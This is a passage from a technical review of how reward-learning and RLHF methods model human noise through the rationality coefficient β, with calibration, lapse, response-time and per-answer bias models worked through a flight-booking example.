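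In one test, the true β was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops. A robot that assumed β = 1 for all three treated demonstrations as ten times as reliable as they were, and comparisons as a tenth as reliable. Using the correct values to select queries was particularly important in this test. In a second test, the robot assumed β = 10, while the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. The robot mostly asked for demonstrations whichever values it used to choose queries, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting the responses than for choosing queries.

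The two tests complicate the advice to err on the low side. Underestimating β for every type by the same factor may be fairly safe when the robot only has to interpret answers, but to choose between types, it needs a good estimate of their relative reliability.

#### Seven users

Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The experimenters deliberately made the demonstrations difficult by having the on-screen marker move six times a second and keep sliding in its last direction unless the user pressed a key. For comparisons, users had unlimited time and could see how many steps each path spent on each colour.

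For each reward, the robot fitted β to the user's feedback on the other four. Compared with the default β, the fitted β significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), which users answered almost perfectly.

The p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence. Ghosal and colleagues computed their standard errors over 35 trials, but these came from only seven people, and trials by the same person aren't independent. Users also saw the reward on the screen during both calibration and testing. The study therefore shows that a β fitted on one displayed reward carries over to another, but it doesn't test whether β carries over to a person's own preferences.

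### How much the proofs support a low β

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice to err on the low side when setting β with three propositions. The first is that if the person chooses optimally, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the robot assumes. The proof compares only the numerators of the softmax probabilities, although the denominators also depend on the reward.

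Alice's flights provide a counterexample. Her true w is 3, but her correct choice of the $8 day flight over the $6 red-eye is most likely under w = 6 for any positive, finite β the assistant assumes. Fixing the length of the weights at 1 doesn't repair the proof, because after one comparison the most likely weights point along the difference in features between the two options, regardless of where the true weights point.

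The best of K options has a softmax probability of at least 1/K. Since no probability can exceed 1, an optimal answer to a two-option question can reduce the odds of the true reward against any rival by a factor of at most 2. But a mistaken answer can reduce them by an arbitrarily large factor if the assumed rationality coefficient β is high enough.

These small losses can still add up when a robot assumes a low β for a very reliable person. Suppose Alice makes no mistakes, and takes the day flight 20 times when it costs $2 more and the red-eye once when the day flight costs $5 more. At β = 1, the most likely value of w is about $5.46, which wrongly implies that she should have paid the extra $5 for the day flight.

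The second proposition is that the robot becomes more confident as β increases. The proof covers only β = 0 and the limit of infinite β, and the claim can fail in between. If the assistant considers only the values $3 and $6, and Alice takes the first day flight, their probabilities are 0.43 and 0.57 at β = 1. The probabilities are equal at β = 0 and in the limit, where Alice is certain to choose that flight under either value. The assistant is therefore most confident at an intermediate β. A sufficiently high β still eliminates every reward under which the person's choice was a mistake.

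The third proposition, that a suboptimal choice makes the likelihood of the true reward shrink exponentially with β, is correct as an upper bound. With more than two options, the likelihood can rise slightly before it falls. For Alice's original three flights, the probability that she takes the second-best one rises from 0.333 at β = 0 to 0.346 at β = 0.2, then drops to 0.259 at β = 1. The argument still holds when β is large, where one mistake can outweigh a lot of correct evidence. The case for erring toward a low β is good, but it rests on the third proposition and the simulations, and the first two propositions add little support.

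### Default values

The simplest approach is to fix β at 1. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this the usual assumption, often made by leaving β out of the formula. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), for instance, has no explicit β. It compares the learned rewards to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

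The default value does no harm if the reward can have any size and all the evidence is of one kind, because the fitted reward becomes larger for a more reliable person. The value matters if a prior or a penalty limits the size of the reward, or if the length of w is fixed. It also matters if the robot combines comparisons with demonstrations, since one rescaling of the reward can't correct for two different levels of noise.

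### Fitting β to a known reward

Calibration doesn't require a grid world. Suppose Alice books flights for a colleague who has written down exactly how much they would pay to avoid stops and red-eyes. In each of 20 pairs, one flight is better for the colleague by $1, and she picks it 16 times. The fitted β makes the softmax probability equal to 16/20:

1 / (1 + exp(−β)) = 0.8, so β = log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39

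The standard error comes from the curvature of the log-likelihood. For n answers at a reward gap of x, each with probability p of being correct, it is

1 / √(n x² p(1 − p)) = 1 / √(20 × 1² × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56

An approximate 95 per cent interval for β runs from 0.3 to 2.5. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the estimate would take about 325 answers. Larger gaps can help a little. The most informative gap is the one at which Alice gets about 92 per cent of answers right, which is about $1.73 in this example, and using it lowers the standard error for 20 answers to 0.47. If Alice got all 20 right, the fitted β would be infinite, so the assistant also needs a prior or an upper limit on β.

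Because β is so uncertain, averaging the likelihood over plausible values is better than treating 1.39 as exact. At β = 1.39, Alice has a 1.5 per cent chance of a slip when the gap is $3. Averaging over 1.39 and the values one standard error above and below it gives 3.2 per cent. Slips are much more likely at low values of β, so averaging gives some of the protection of a low β without lowering it arbitrarily.

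*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses a related procedure. A planner fits the product βw, estimates β for each person, and divides the product by that estimate to get w. The division magnifies errors when β is small. If the product for a red-eye flight is 3 and β is 1.39, then w is $2.16, but raising β by one standard error gives $1.54 and lowering it by one gives $3.61.

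The main weakness of calibration is that following someone else's instructions is a different task from answering by your own tastes. Alice may add up her colleague's preferences carefully but answer questions about her own on impulse. Still, the known reward also makes it possible to check whether the softmax rule fits. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) points out that if the rule can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, we can't expect a robot to infer the right reward from behaviour alone. A very low fitted β may also be a warning sign, because the closest the rule can get to consistently suboptimal choices is random choice, as *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) notes.

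### Fitting β and the weights together

Contrary to the survey's claim, the agent can estimate β without a calibration reward if the scale of the weights w is fixed. It can then put a prior on β and update a joint belief about β and w.

Suppose Alice's assistant gives β = 1 and β = 5 equal probability, and considers the same three values of w. She slips on the first question and then answers a repeat of it correctly. The assistant learns little about β from the slip alone, because at β = 5 it could mean she doesn't mind red-eyes. But two contradictory answers are 48 times as likely at β = 1 as at β = 5, averaged over w, so the probability of β = 5 falls from 50 per cent to 2 per cent. The assistant has learned about her reliability without knowing her preferences. This works only if she answers the repeat afresh; otherwise she will seem more reliable than she is.

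Joint fitting is also computationally convenient for comparisons. The log-likelihood isn't generally jointly concave in β and w, but it is concave in the product βw, and the agent can recover both by dividing by the price coefficient. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* shows that the two parameterizations have the same unique maximum if the estimate exists and the price coefficient isn't zero.

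The other parameters are hard to infer when β is close to zero. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) fixes the best and worst utilities by convention so that it can estimate the noise. But when β is zero, every choice is random, and the data contain no information about the other parameters. An agent that allows very small values of β may therefore explain a few answers that conflict with its beliefs as random, and keep almost any belief about w.

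Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, applied joint inference to language models. They trained a library of models, each to score well on one measure of quality. From a user's comparisons, their system infers a joint posterior over the models' weights and a temperature, 1/β, then samples from it and combines the models using the average weights. The weights can't be negative and must sum to 1, which fixes their scale.

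In simulations where the assumed model and prior were correct, 90 per cent intervals for the scaled weights, βw, contained the true values 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25. This is close to the intended 90 per cent, but intervals based only on the prior had similar coverage and width. There were between 16 and 29 weights to learn, so 10 or 25 answers had barely narrowed them down.

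The more cautious estimates didn't always produce better models either. With 100 comparisons, simulated users preferred the resulting text to that of an equal-weight combination on all three tasks. But when Shen and colleagues fitted the same softmax model without the priors, users preferred the Bayesian version's text only 28 per cent of the time for summaries, 45 per cent for captions and 43 per cent for stories. The priors made the weights vary less between samples of answers, but also pulled them towards equality, which may have made the text less tailored to each user.

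Shen and colleagues rescale the differences between each pair of replies so that the largest is 1. This keeps the direction of the trade-off but discards its overall size, so the model predicts the same error rate for a barely noticeable difference as for a large one in the same direction. People err more on close pairs, but the model can infer little about strength of preference from this.

### Using other people's answers

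A system with many users can use a hierarchical prior, treating each person's β as a draw from a shared distribution that it estimates from everyone's answers. This partial pooling gives more stable individual estimates, according to *Placebo Intervention Enhances Reward Learning in Healthy Individuals*. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* uses a normal prior for the group's average β, centred on 1 and cut off at zero, and a separate prior for how much β varies between people.

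Suppose earlier users had an average β of 1 per dollar, with a standard deviation of 0.4. If both this distribution and the uncertainty in Alice's calibration are roughly normal, the assistant can weight the two estimates by the inverse of their variances:

(1 / 0.4² × 1 + 1 / 0.56² × 1.39) / (1 / 0.4² + 1 / 0.56²) = 1.13

The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.56 from her 20 answers alone. The prior would also keep the estimate finite if she had answered every question correctly.

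Pooling is most useful for a new user, but it can be risky for an unusual one. If someone is much noisier than the rest, the assistant will start with too high a β for them, which is more dangerous than starting too low. All the users must also share a reward scale, or the prior will mix differences in reliability with differences in units. Some systems don't use a single coefficient. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, varies β from answer to answer according to each answer's expected reliability.

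### Values measured from people

Published values of β cover a wide range, partly because they are in different units. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports an average of 18 in a task where people learned which option was better from wins and losses. This β multiplies learned estimates of those outcomes, so it can't be used to predict how Alice would react to a one-dollar difference. Even within the task, the fitted β was lower when the outcomes were noisier. In tests with simulated choices, the fitting method recovered very low values of β poorly.

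*Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) fitted simulated partners to recordings of human play. Two versions of these partners had fitted temperatures, which were about 0.07 (β of about 14) for one kind of decision and 0.25 to 0.29 (β between 3.5 and 4) for another. So a single β may not describe even one person's choices within one activity.

In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent a person's fitted parameters are over time and across tasks. They gave 548 people five tasks involving learning, effort and gambling, and fitted hierarchical models to each. When 115 of them returned two weeks later, the parameters had good to excellent reliability. Across tasks, parameters with similar meanings were generally unrelated, with a partial exception for those resembling β. A β fitted to a person's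 answers about flights last week is therefore a reasonable starting point for this week's flight questions, but a poor substitute for calibration on a different kind of question.

The wording of a question can also affect how closely people's answers follow the softmax model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people judged short paths on a grid. When the question emphasised the sum of rewards, their answers were significantly closer to the softmax model based on that sum. Each condition had only nine people, but the result suggests that designers should calibrate β with the same wording and display they will use to learn the reward.

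## Letting the noise vary by question, person and answer

With a single β, the probability of every mistake depends on the reward gap in the same way. But Alice can misread a departure time no matter how much she dislikes red-eyes, and she may compare prices carefully while skimming everything else. Other response models allow for such differences but need extra assumptions or data.

### Answers at random

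The simplest change is to assume that the person gives a share ε of their answers at random, whatever the options are. With K options, the response model becomes

P(option i) = (1 − ε) × (softmax probability of i) + ε/K

where ε is the lapse rate. If ε = 0.1 and there are two options, every answer has a probability between 0.05 and 0.95 under any weights. One answer therefore can't shift the odds between two sets of weights by more than 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1. The limit is looser for longer questions, reaching 46 to 1 with five options.

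Suppose Alice again slips on the first question and takes the $6 red-eye over the $8 day flight. At β = 5, the plain softmax rule gave the values $0, $3 and $6 probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero. With a lapse rate of 0.1, the probabilities are 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The assistant's best guess is still wrong, but it now has a reason to ask again. Learning w exactly would improve its next booking by 24 cents on average, compared with 0.7 cents under the plain rule.

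Lapses also change what the assistant learns from a contradiction. If Alice answers the same question correctly the second time, the probabilities become 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32, almost back to the prior. Under the plain rule, $3 would become almost certain, because two opposite answers are likely only if the flights are nearly equal in value to her. That inference is right if Alice was wavering, but if she misread the screen and would really pay $6 to avoid a red-eye, the assistant becomes confident of the wrong value.

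To estimate ε, the modeller needs questions with obvious answers, such as a choice between two flights where one is cheaper and better, because a lapse looks like an ordinary softmax error when the options are close. Even with obvious questions, a precise estimate takes many answers. Half of all random answers to a two-option question are right, so someone who gets one obvious question in fifty wrong has a lapse rate of 0.04. After 100 such questions, the standard error of the estimate is still about 0.03.

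The lapse model is a special case of a method that Losey and O'Malley (2019) describe in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*. Their robot averages the likelihood over several strategies that a person might use to answer. In the lapse model, the two strategies are choosing by the softmax rule and choosing at random.

Losey and O'Malley simulated people teaching a robot to sort screws by length. Each person pointed to a screw that counted as short. Some tended to choose one close to the borderline, while others chose any short screw at random. In one test, 90 per cent of users followed the first strategy, but the robot started by giving the two strategies equal probability. A robot that never updated these probabilities sorted worse than one that assumed everybody followed the first strategy. A robot that updated them for each user eventually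 performed as well as one that was given the user's strategy from the start. A fixed lapse rate carries the same risk if it is badly wrong, although a person may lapse on some answers and not others, whereas each simulated user kept to one strategy.

### Gaussian errors and differences too small to notice

Thurstone's normally distributed errors lead to the probit model. Benavoli and colleagues write it as

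P(A) = Φ((R(A) − R(B)) / (√2 σ))

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in each judged reward, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The case for it is that the sum of many small independent errors is roughly normal. It needs no more data than the softmax rule, because σ simply replaces β.

The two models differ most in the probability they give to large mistakes. When the gap between two flights is $1, Alice picks the better one 73 per cent of the time under both the softmax rule with β = 1 and the probit model with σ = $1.15. When the gap is $3, the probability of a mistake is 4.7 per cent under the softmax rule and 3.2 per cent under the probit model. When the gap is $10, the probabilities are about 1 in 22,000 and 4 in 10 billion. One misread listing can therefore distort the inference much more under the probit model, which makes a lapse rate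 more valuable there.

People may also be unable to perceive a small difference between options. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists this limit of discernibility among the reasons why people depart from rational choice. Benavoli and colleagues model it with a rule that has no random errors. The person chooses the better option if its reward is higher by more than some limit, and otherwise declines to choose. They point out that forcing a choice when the difference is within the limit produces mistakes, which the robot then has to treat as noise.

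Using this rule directly as a likelihood brings back the problem with perfect choice. If the assistant puts Alice's limit at $1.50 and she picks the day flight when it costs $2 more, it concludes that avoiding a red-eye is worth more than $3.50 to her. This gives her true value of $3 a probability of zero, so a practical version of the rule needs some noise as well as a limit.

### An "about equal" answer

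Bıyık and colleagues combine the two in a model with a third answer, "about equal", which they adapted from work by Krishnan in 1977. It has a threshold δ, the smallest difference the person can perceive:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(A) − R(B)))

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

The formula follows from the noisy-value account of the softmax rule. The person picks A if it seems better than B by more than δ, picks B if it seems better than A by more than δ, and otherwise says "about equal". At δ = 0, the probability of "about equal" is zero and the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax rule. When the rewards are equal and δ = 1, the person says "about equal" with probability 0.46 and picks each option with probability 0.27. For a β other than 1, βR replaces R throughout.

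On Alice's first question, with β = 1 and δ = 1, she picks the right flight 50 per cent of the time, says "about equal" 38 per cent of the time and picks the wrong flight 12 per cent of the time. Without the "about equal" option, she would pick the wrong flight 27 per cent of the time.

The extra answer is also informative. If Alice says "about equal", the probabilities of $0, $3 and $6 become 0.34, 0.59 and 0.06. The probability of her true value, $3, rises more than it did after a correct choice under the ordinary rule, which raised it only to 0.40. Choosing the day flight could mean that she dislikes red-eyes moderately or very strongly, while "about equal" is evidence against both extremes.

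Bıyık and colleagues tested the model with 100 simulated reward functions in each of four robot environments. Allowing a third answer, "about equal", consistently reduced the number of wrong answers. To test whether the "about equal" answers themselves helped, they compared a robot that learned from them with one that discarded them. Learning from them improved the estimated weights in three environments and made little difference in the fourth.

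The model also needs a value for δ, which probably differs between people. In another simulation, each user had a δ drawn at random between 0 and 2, and the robot was told only that δ wasn't negative. It learned more slowly than when it was given δ, but faster than from forced choices. Estimating δ and the weights together takes more computation, and the same method can also estimate β. All of these answers came from the assumed model, and the user study offered only forced choices, so the results don't show how real people use the third option.

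Real people might use an "equally good" answer for pairs they can't compare as well as for pairs they value equally. A designer could offer separate answers for the two cases, but the response model would then need a probability for each. In *Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) propose a rationality model for incomparability in learning from pairs of trajectories.

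### Noise that depends on the situation

A question can be hard even when one option is clearly better. Two flights that differ only in price are easier to compare than two that differ in airline, timing and baggage rules, even if the overall gap in value is the same. A model can allow for this by making β a function of the question x:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x) × (R(A) − R(B))))

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan, 2024) adjusts β using either signs of difficulty in the person's behaviour, such as clicks and time spent, or a model's prediction of how hard the question was. Merker and colleagues let β differ between features. In each case the modeller needs enough answers to see how the error rate changes with difficulty at a fixed reward gap. If all the hard questions also involve small gaps, the modeller can't separate the two causes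 of error.

In a demonstration, difficulty can change along the way. A person steering a robot may be precise in open space and clumsy in a narrow passage. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces the constant with a function of the state, β(s). If r(s) is the reward in state s, the probability of a path is proportional to

exp(Σ β(s) r(s))

with the sum running over the states on the path. Both β(s) and r(s) are weighted sums of the same features, each with its own weights.

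One person's demonstrations can't show which set of weights belongs to the reward and which to β(s), because only the product appears in the formula and swapping the two sets leaves it unchanged. Lerner therefore needs demonstrations from several people who want the same thing but differ in where they are skilful. The weights they share then belong to the reward, and the weights that vary between them belong to β(s).

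The formula also models clumsiness in an odd way. Suppose a person dislikes each step on a rug by 5, and β is 0.2 on the rug and 1 elsewhere. The model predicts the same paths as for someone who dislikes each step on the rug by only 1 and has β = 1 everywhere. The lower β therefore makes the modelled person more willing to cross the rug, whereas someone who knows they are clumsy in a difficult place might go out of their way to avoid it.

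Lerner reports recovering the parameters in a simple grid world, from paths that the model generated. Lerner also planned to test the model on recordings of 88 people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, but did not complete the experiments. The idea is reasonable, but there is little evidence so far that it describes people better than a constant β.

### Noise that depends on the person

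If several people answer questions about the same reward, each person m can have their own coefficient, β_m, in the softmax rule.

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, assumed that the agent knows every β_m and studied which person it should ask. They proved that the agent's belief converges to the true weights after enough random questions to people whose β is positive and finite. They found that the most reliable person isn't always the most useful one to ask.

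The flight example shows why. Suppose the assistant has narrowed w to $3 or $6, which are equally likely, and can ask about a day flight that costs $2 more than a red-eye. Someone with β = 5 would choose the day flight at least 99.3 per cent of the time under either value, so the answer reveals almost nothing about w. Someone with β = 1 would choose it 73 per cent of the time if w is $3 and 98 per cent of the time if w is $6. The expected information gain is 0.108 bits from the less reliable person and 0.003 bits from the more reliable one.

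In Barnett and colleagues' simulation, the agent learned how much people cared about a restaurant's cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options. It could ask any of 21 people with values of β from 0 to 4. The agent formed more accurate beliefs when it chose the person with the best expected improvement than when it always asked the most reliable person, always asked someone with β = 1 or chose someone at random. It asked reliable people first, to find out which features were good or bad, and then noisier people, whose error rates showed how large the differences were.

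The advantage of asking noisy people depends partly on the questions, which Barnett and colleagues drew at random. If the assistant could raise the day flight's extra cost to $4.50, someone with β = 5 would almost always choose the red-eye if w is $3 and the day flight if w is $6. One answer would then nearly settle which value of w is right. An agent that can choose its questions freely therefore has less need to ask unreliable people.

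People may also charge different amounts for their time. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives each teacher a β and a price per question. At each step, the agent either asks a teacher or acts on its current beliefs and collects the reward. A cheap, noisy teacher can be better than an expensive, reliable one, and at some point further questions aren't worth their price.

The agent seldom knows the values of β_m in advance. Yamagata and colleagues (2024), in *Relatively Rational*, estimate them together with the rewards, without separate calibration. This works if everyone shares the same reward. Suppose two people answer the same question many times, and one chooses the better option 88 per cent of the time and the other 73 per cent. The log-odds are about 2 and 1, so the first person's β is about twice the second's, whatever the difference in reward between the options.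 The modeller can learn only this ratio from the answers and still has to fix the overall scale.

Yamagata and colleagues also analysed the errors that come from assuming everyone is equally reliable. They reported better results than standard methods when they used the learned rewards to train agents from people's advice. But if the shared-reward assumption is false, a difference in taste looks like unreliability. A traveller who sleeps well on planes and always takes the cheaper red-eye would get a low β in a group that dislikes red-eyes, even though he never makes a mistake.

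Freedman makes the opposite choice in the jury of reward models, giving each person their own weights but setting β = 1 for everyone. Larger weights can then represent greater reliability, but not if the weights must be non-negative and sum to 1, as in Freedman's starting formula.

### How long the person took

The same answer can come from preferences of very different strength. Whether Alice prefers a flight by $4 or by $10, she will nearly always choose it, so her choices hardly distinguish the two cases. She would probably choose faster if she preferred it by $10.

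The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to explain decision times, links speed to preference. While the person considers A and B, evidence accumulates as a random walk. The walk drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward gap g = R(A) − R(B). The person picks A when the evidence reaches a barrier at a, and B when it reaches −a. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the resulting formulas:

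P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ag))

average decision time = (a/g) × tanh(ag), or a² if g = 0

The first formula is the softmax rule with β = 2a, so the rationality coefficient can also be interpreted as a measure of caution. A cautious person sets a high barrier and takes longer, but makes fewer mistakes.

Suppose Alice's β is 1 and she takes 5 seconds on average to decide between flights of equal value to her. The model then predicts:

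| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better flight | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.50 | 5.0 seconds |
| $1 | 0.73 | 4.6 seconds |
| $4 | 0.98 | 2.4 seconds |
| $10 | 0.99995 | 1.0 second |

Choices are most informative near the top of the table and times are most informative near the bottom.

Even one timed answer has a likelihood with a peak. If c is 1 when the answer is A and −1 when it is B, and the decision took time t, the likelihood of a gap g is proportional to exp(acg − g²t/2), which is highest at g = ac/t. For example, if Alice takes 4 seconds to choose the day flight that costs $2 more, the most likely gap is $2.50, which puts the value of avoiding a red-eye at $4.50. With a flat prior the standard deviation is $2.24, so this is weak evidence, but the choice without its time would have put no upper limit on the value.

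The 2024 work on bandits (problems in which a learner must find the best of several options by trying them) used a simpler method that doesn't require knowing a. The average choice, with A counted as 1 and B as −1, divided by the average decision time equals g/a. Linear regression on these ratios gives the weights up to a common scale, which is enough to rank the options. The researchers fitted the diffusion model to each participant in three existing datasets of human choices and response times, then simulated a system learning that participant's favourite option. Using times as well as choices consistently reduced the chance of recommending the wrong option. Times helped most when preferences were strong. In tests on synthetic data, they added little when preferences were weak but didn't make the results worse.

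The system also needs to know how long the person spent reading the question before starting to decide. In the simulations, ignoring this delay made little difference. Distraction may be a bigger problem, because someone who pauses to answer the phone appears to have a weak preference, and someone who clicks at random to finish sooner appears to have a strong one. The researchers suggest tracking eye movements to filter out inattentive answers.

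Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, proved that under a diffusion model with linear rewards, using response times makes the error grow only polynomially with the size of the rewards. The error of standard methods grows exponentially, because the chance of an informative mistake shrinks exponentially as the gap in reward grows. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) concerns models that adapt to a new kind of person from examples in the prompt, without retraining. Adding response times to the choices makes it possible to guarantee correct adaptation to every unseen reward, which choices alone can't do. The proposed prompts contain timed answers from several people who share the same reward, and the barriers are at ±½, which corresponds to β = 1.

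These guarantees depend on a particular model of timing. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker assumption that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within a group of comparable answers, such as one person's. The method sorts the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and fits rewards so that faster choices tend to have larger gaps between the rewards of the chosen and rejected options. An extra item with a gap of zero at the bottom of each list pushes the model to give every chosen option a higher reward than the rejected one. With only one comparison in a group, the method reduces to the usual softmax fit.

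In simulations where people's speeds differed, Kaufmann and colleagues' method needed only 61 to 83 per cent as much data as a choice-only model to perform equally well. The benefit disappeared when they shuffled the response times, which shows that it came from the information in those times. The simulated times followed the assumed relationship between speed and preference, so the reduction in data may be different with real people. They also tested the method on language data, but used agreement between annotators rather than response times as the sign of how strong a preference was.

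### A score for every answer

In the most detailed version, β changes with each answer. Horter, Markham and colleagues use a language model to judge whether a cognitive bias influenced the option that the person chose. One of their examples is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active woman and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The judge gives the answer a bias score D between 0 and 1, and the formula

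β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

converts the score into a rationality coefficient. θ is the score at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β changes around it. The reward model then minimises −log σ(βg) for each answer, where σ is the logistic function and g is the reward of the chosen option minus that of the rejected one.

Horter and colleagues used two collections of questions that tend to provoke biased answers. BRU has 205 multiple-choice questions covering eight biases. CogBias has about 30,000 cases, and they used 29 kinds of bias from it. They turned each question into a choice between an unbiased answer and a biased one. To imitate unreliable annotators, they labelled the biased answer as preferred in three quarters of the training pairs. They trained a reward model on these labels, used it to fine-tune a language model, and counted how often the language model gave the unbiased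 answer to new questions.

| Model | CogBias | BRU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned with β = 1 for every answer | about 2% | about 10% |
| Fine-tuned with β set for each answer | 67.6% | 49.2% |

Before fine-tuning, the language model gave the unbiased answer to 42.4 per cent of the CogBias questions. Fine-tuning with a varying β therefore improved its score even though most of the labels were wrong. The fine-tuned model also beat the original on BRU by 8.3 percentage points, but with only 21 test questions the difference wasn't statistically significant. On CogBias, varying β kept a large advantage over a fixed β when the share of biased labels ranged from one half to five sixths. Scores on TruthfulQA, a general test of truthfulness, didn't change significantly.

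Fixing β at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for every answer did no better than fixing it at 1. This is expected, because a reward model can cancel a constant β by rescaling its rewards, and the biased answers remain in the majority. Scoring only the question failed on BRU for a similar reason, as it gave the biased and unbiased answers to a question the same β. Accuracy was 9.4 per cent, compared with 54.6 per cent when the score depended on the chosen answer.

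The results depend heavily on the judge. On CogBias, accuracy rose by more than 80 points over the fixed-β model for all 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, and by at most one point for the four on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time. The judge for CogBias also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where its scores were consistently reversed.

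The experiment used no human annotators, and every question had a known unbiased answer. On BRU, the judge identified the more biased option 98 per cent of the time, so it could have labelled the training pairs almost perfectly itself. The experiment shows that a good judge can protect a reward model from bad labels. It is weaker evidence about questions of taste, such as Alice's, where no outside judge knows the right answer. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule what people say they prefer could be paternalistic.

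### Does a lower β discount an answer?

Horter and colleagues describe a lower β as giving an answer less weight, but the two are different. In the loss −log σ(βg), an answer pulls the reward gap g upwards with a force of

β × σ(−βg)

If the gap g is already 5 in favour of the chosen option, the pull is 0.007 at β = 1 and 0.054 at β = 0.2, so the answer assumed to be less reliable has eight times the pull. A 95 per cent probability for the chosen option requires a gap of 2.9 at β = 1 but 14.7 at β = 0.2, so the model keeps widening the gap for longer at the lower β.

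An agent can discount an answer directly by multiplying its log-likelihood by a weight, such as 0.2. The pull is then always a fifth of what it would have been. A high lapse rate for that answer is another option, and unlike the weighted version it still gives probabilities that sum to one. The four pulls compare as follows:

| Treatment of the answer | g = −5 | g = 0 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.993 | 0.500 | 0.007 |
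| β = 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.100 | 0.054 |
| β = 1, weight 0.2 | 0.199 | 0.100 | 0.001 |
| β = 1, lapse rate 0.8 | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.002 |

A low β weakens an answer that contradicts the model's current estimates or barely agrees with them. For the two values of β here, it strengthens the answer only when the gap is above about 2.5. At g = −5, the lapse model differs from both β settings by giving the answer almost no weight, treating it as a probable accident.

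The distinction hardly matters when β is close to 0, because the pull can never exceed β. Most of the answers in Horter and colleagues' experiments probably had a β close to 0 or 1. On CogBias they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a bias score of 0.6 gives a β of 0.002 and a score of 0.2 gives 0.998. In effect, the formula removes the answers to which the judge gives high bias scores and keeps the others. They didn't compare this with deleting or reweighting the same answers, so their experiments can't show whether changing β has any advantage.

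The choice matters more for intermediate values, because a wrong β can bias the estimate. If the assistant asks only about day flights that cost $2 more, and a judge wrongly lowers Alice's β from 1 to 0.2, the estimated value of avoiding a red-eye rises from $3 to $7. If the assistant instead keeps β = 1 and gives each answer a weight of 0.2, the estimate stays at the correct $3, but its standard error is about 2.2 times as large.

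## Which questions are worth asking under a given response model

An agent can compare questions before asking any of them by using the response model to predict how much each possible answer would change its belief.

### Information gain

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. Alice's assistant, with three equally likely values for what avoiding a red-eye is worth to her, starts with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits. The information gain of a query is the expected fall in this entropy:

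I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)]

Suppose β = 1 and the assistant asks Alice to choose between the $6 red-eye and the $8 day flight. If she picks the day flight, which she does with probability 0.611 under the prior, the entropy falls to 1.27 bits. If she picks the red-eye, it falls to 0.89 bits. The expected entropy after her answer is 1.12 bits, so the question gains 0.47 bits on average.

This calculation needs a new posterior for every possible answer, but Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. The gain is the average of log P(w | answer) − log P(w), and by Bayes' rule this difference equals log P(answer | w) − log P(answer). Averaging over answers and weights gives

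I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)]

H(answer) is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The other term is the uncertainty that comes from the person's own randomness, which would remain even if the agent knew w, averaged over the agent's belief about w. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) describes this criterion as a search for the question on which plausible parameter values predict the most different answers.

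| Question | Agent's uncertainty | Person's own uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 red-eye or $8 day flight | 0.964 | 0.499 | 0.465 |
| $6 red-eye or $11 day flight | 0.863 | 0.475 | 0.388 |
| Two identical flights | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent is most uncertain about the answer when the flights are identical, but so is Alice, and it learns nothing.

### How the noise changes the best question

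The ranking of questions depends on β. These are the gains, in bits, for a $6 red-eye against day flights at three prices:

| Price of the day flight | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| $9 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| $11 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.90 |

At β = 1, the $9 flight makes the best question of the three because people who would pay $0 or $6 to avoid a red-eye would answer it reliably, although someone who would pay exactly $3 would answer at random. At β = 5, it is the worst question because that person would still answer at random, while the other two questions split the three values almost without error.

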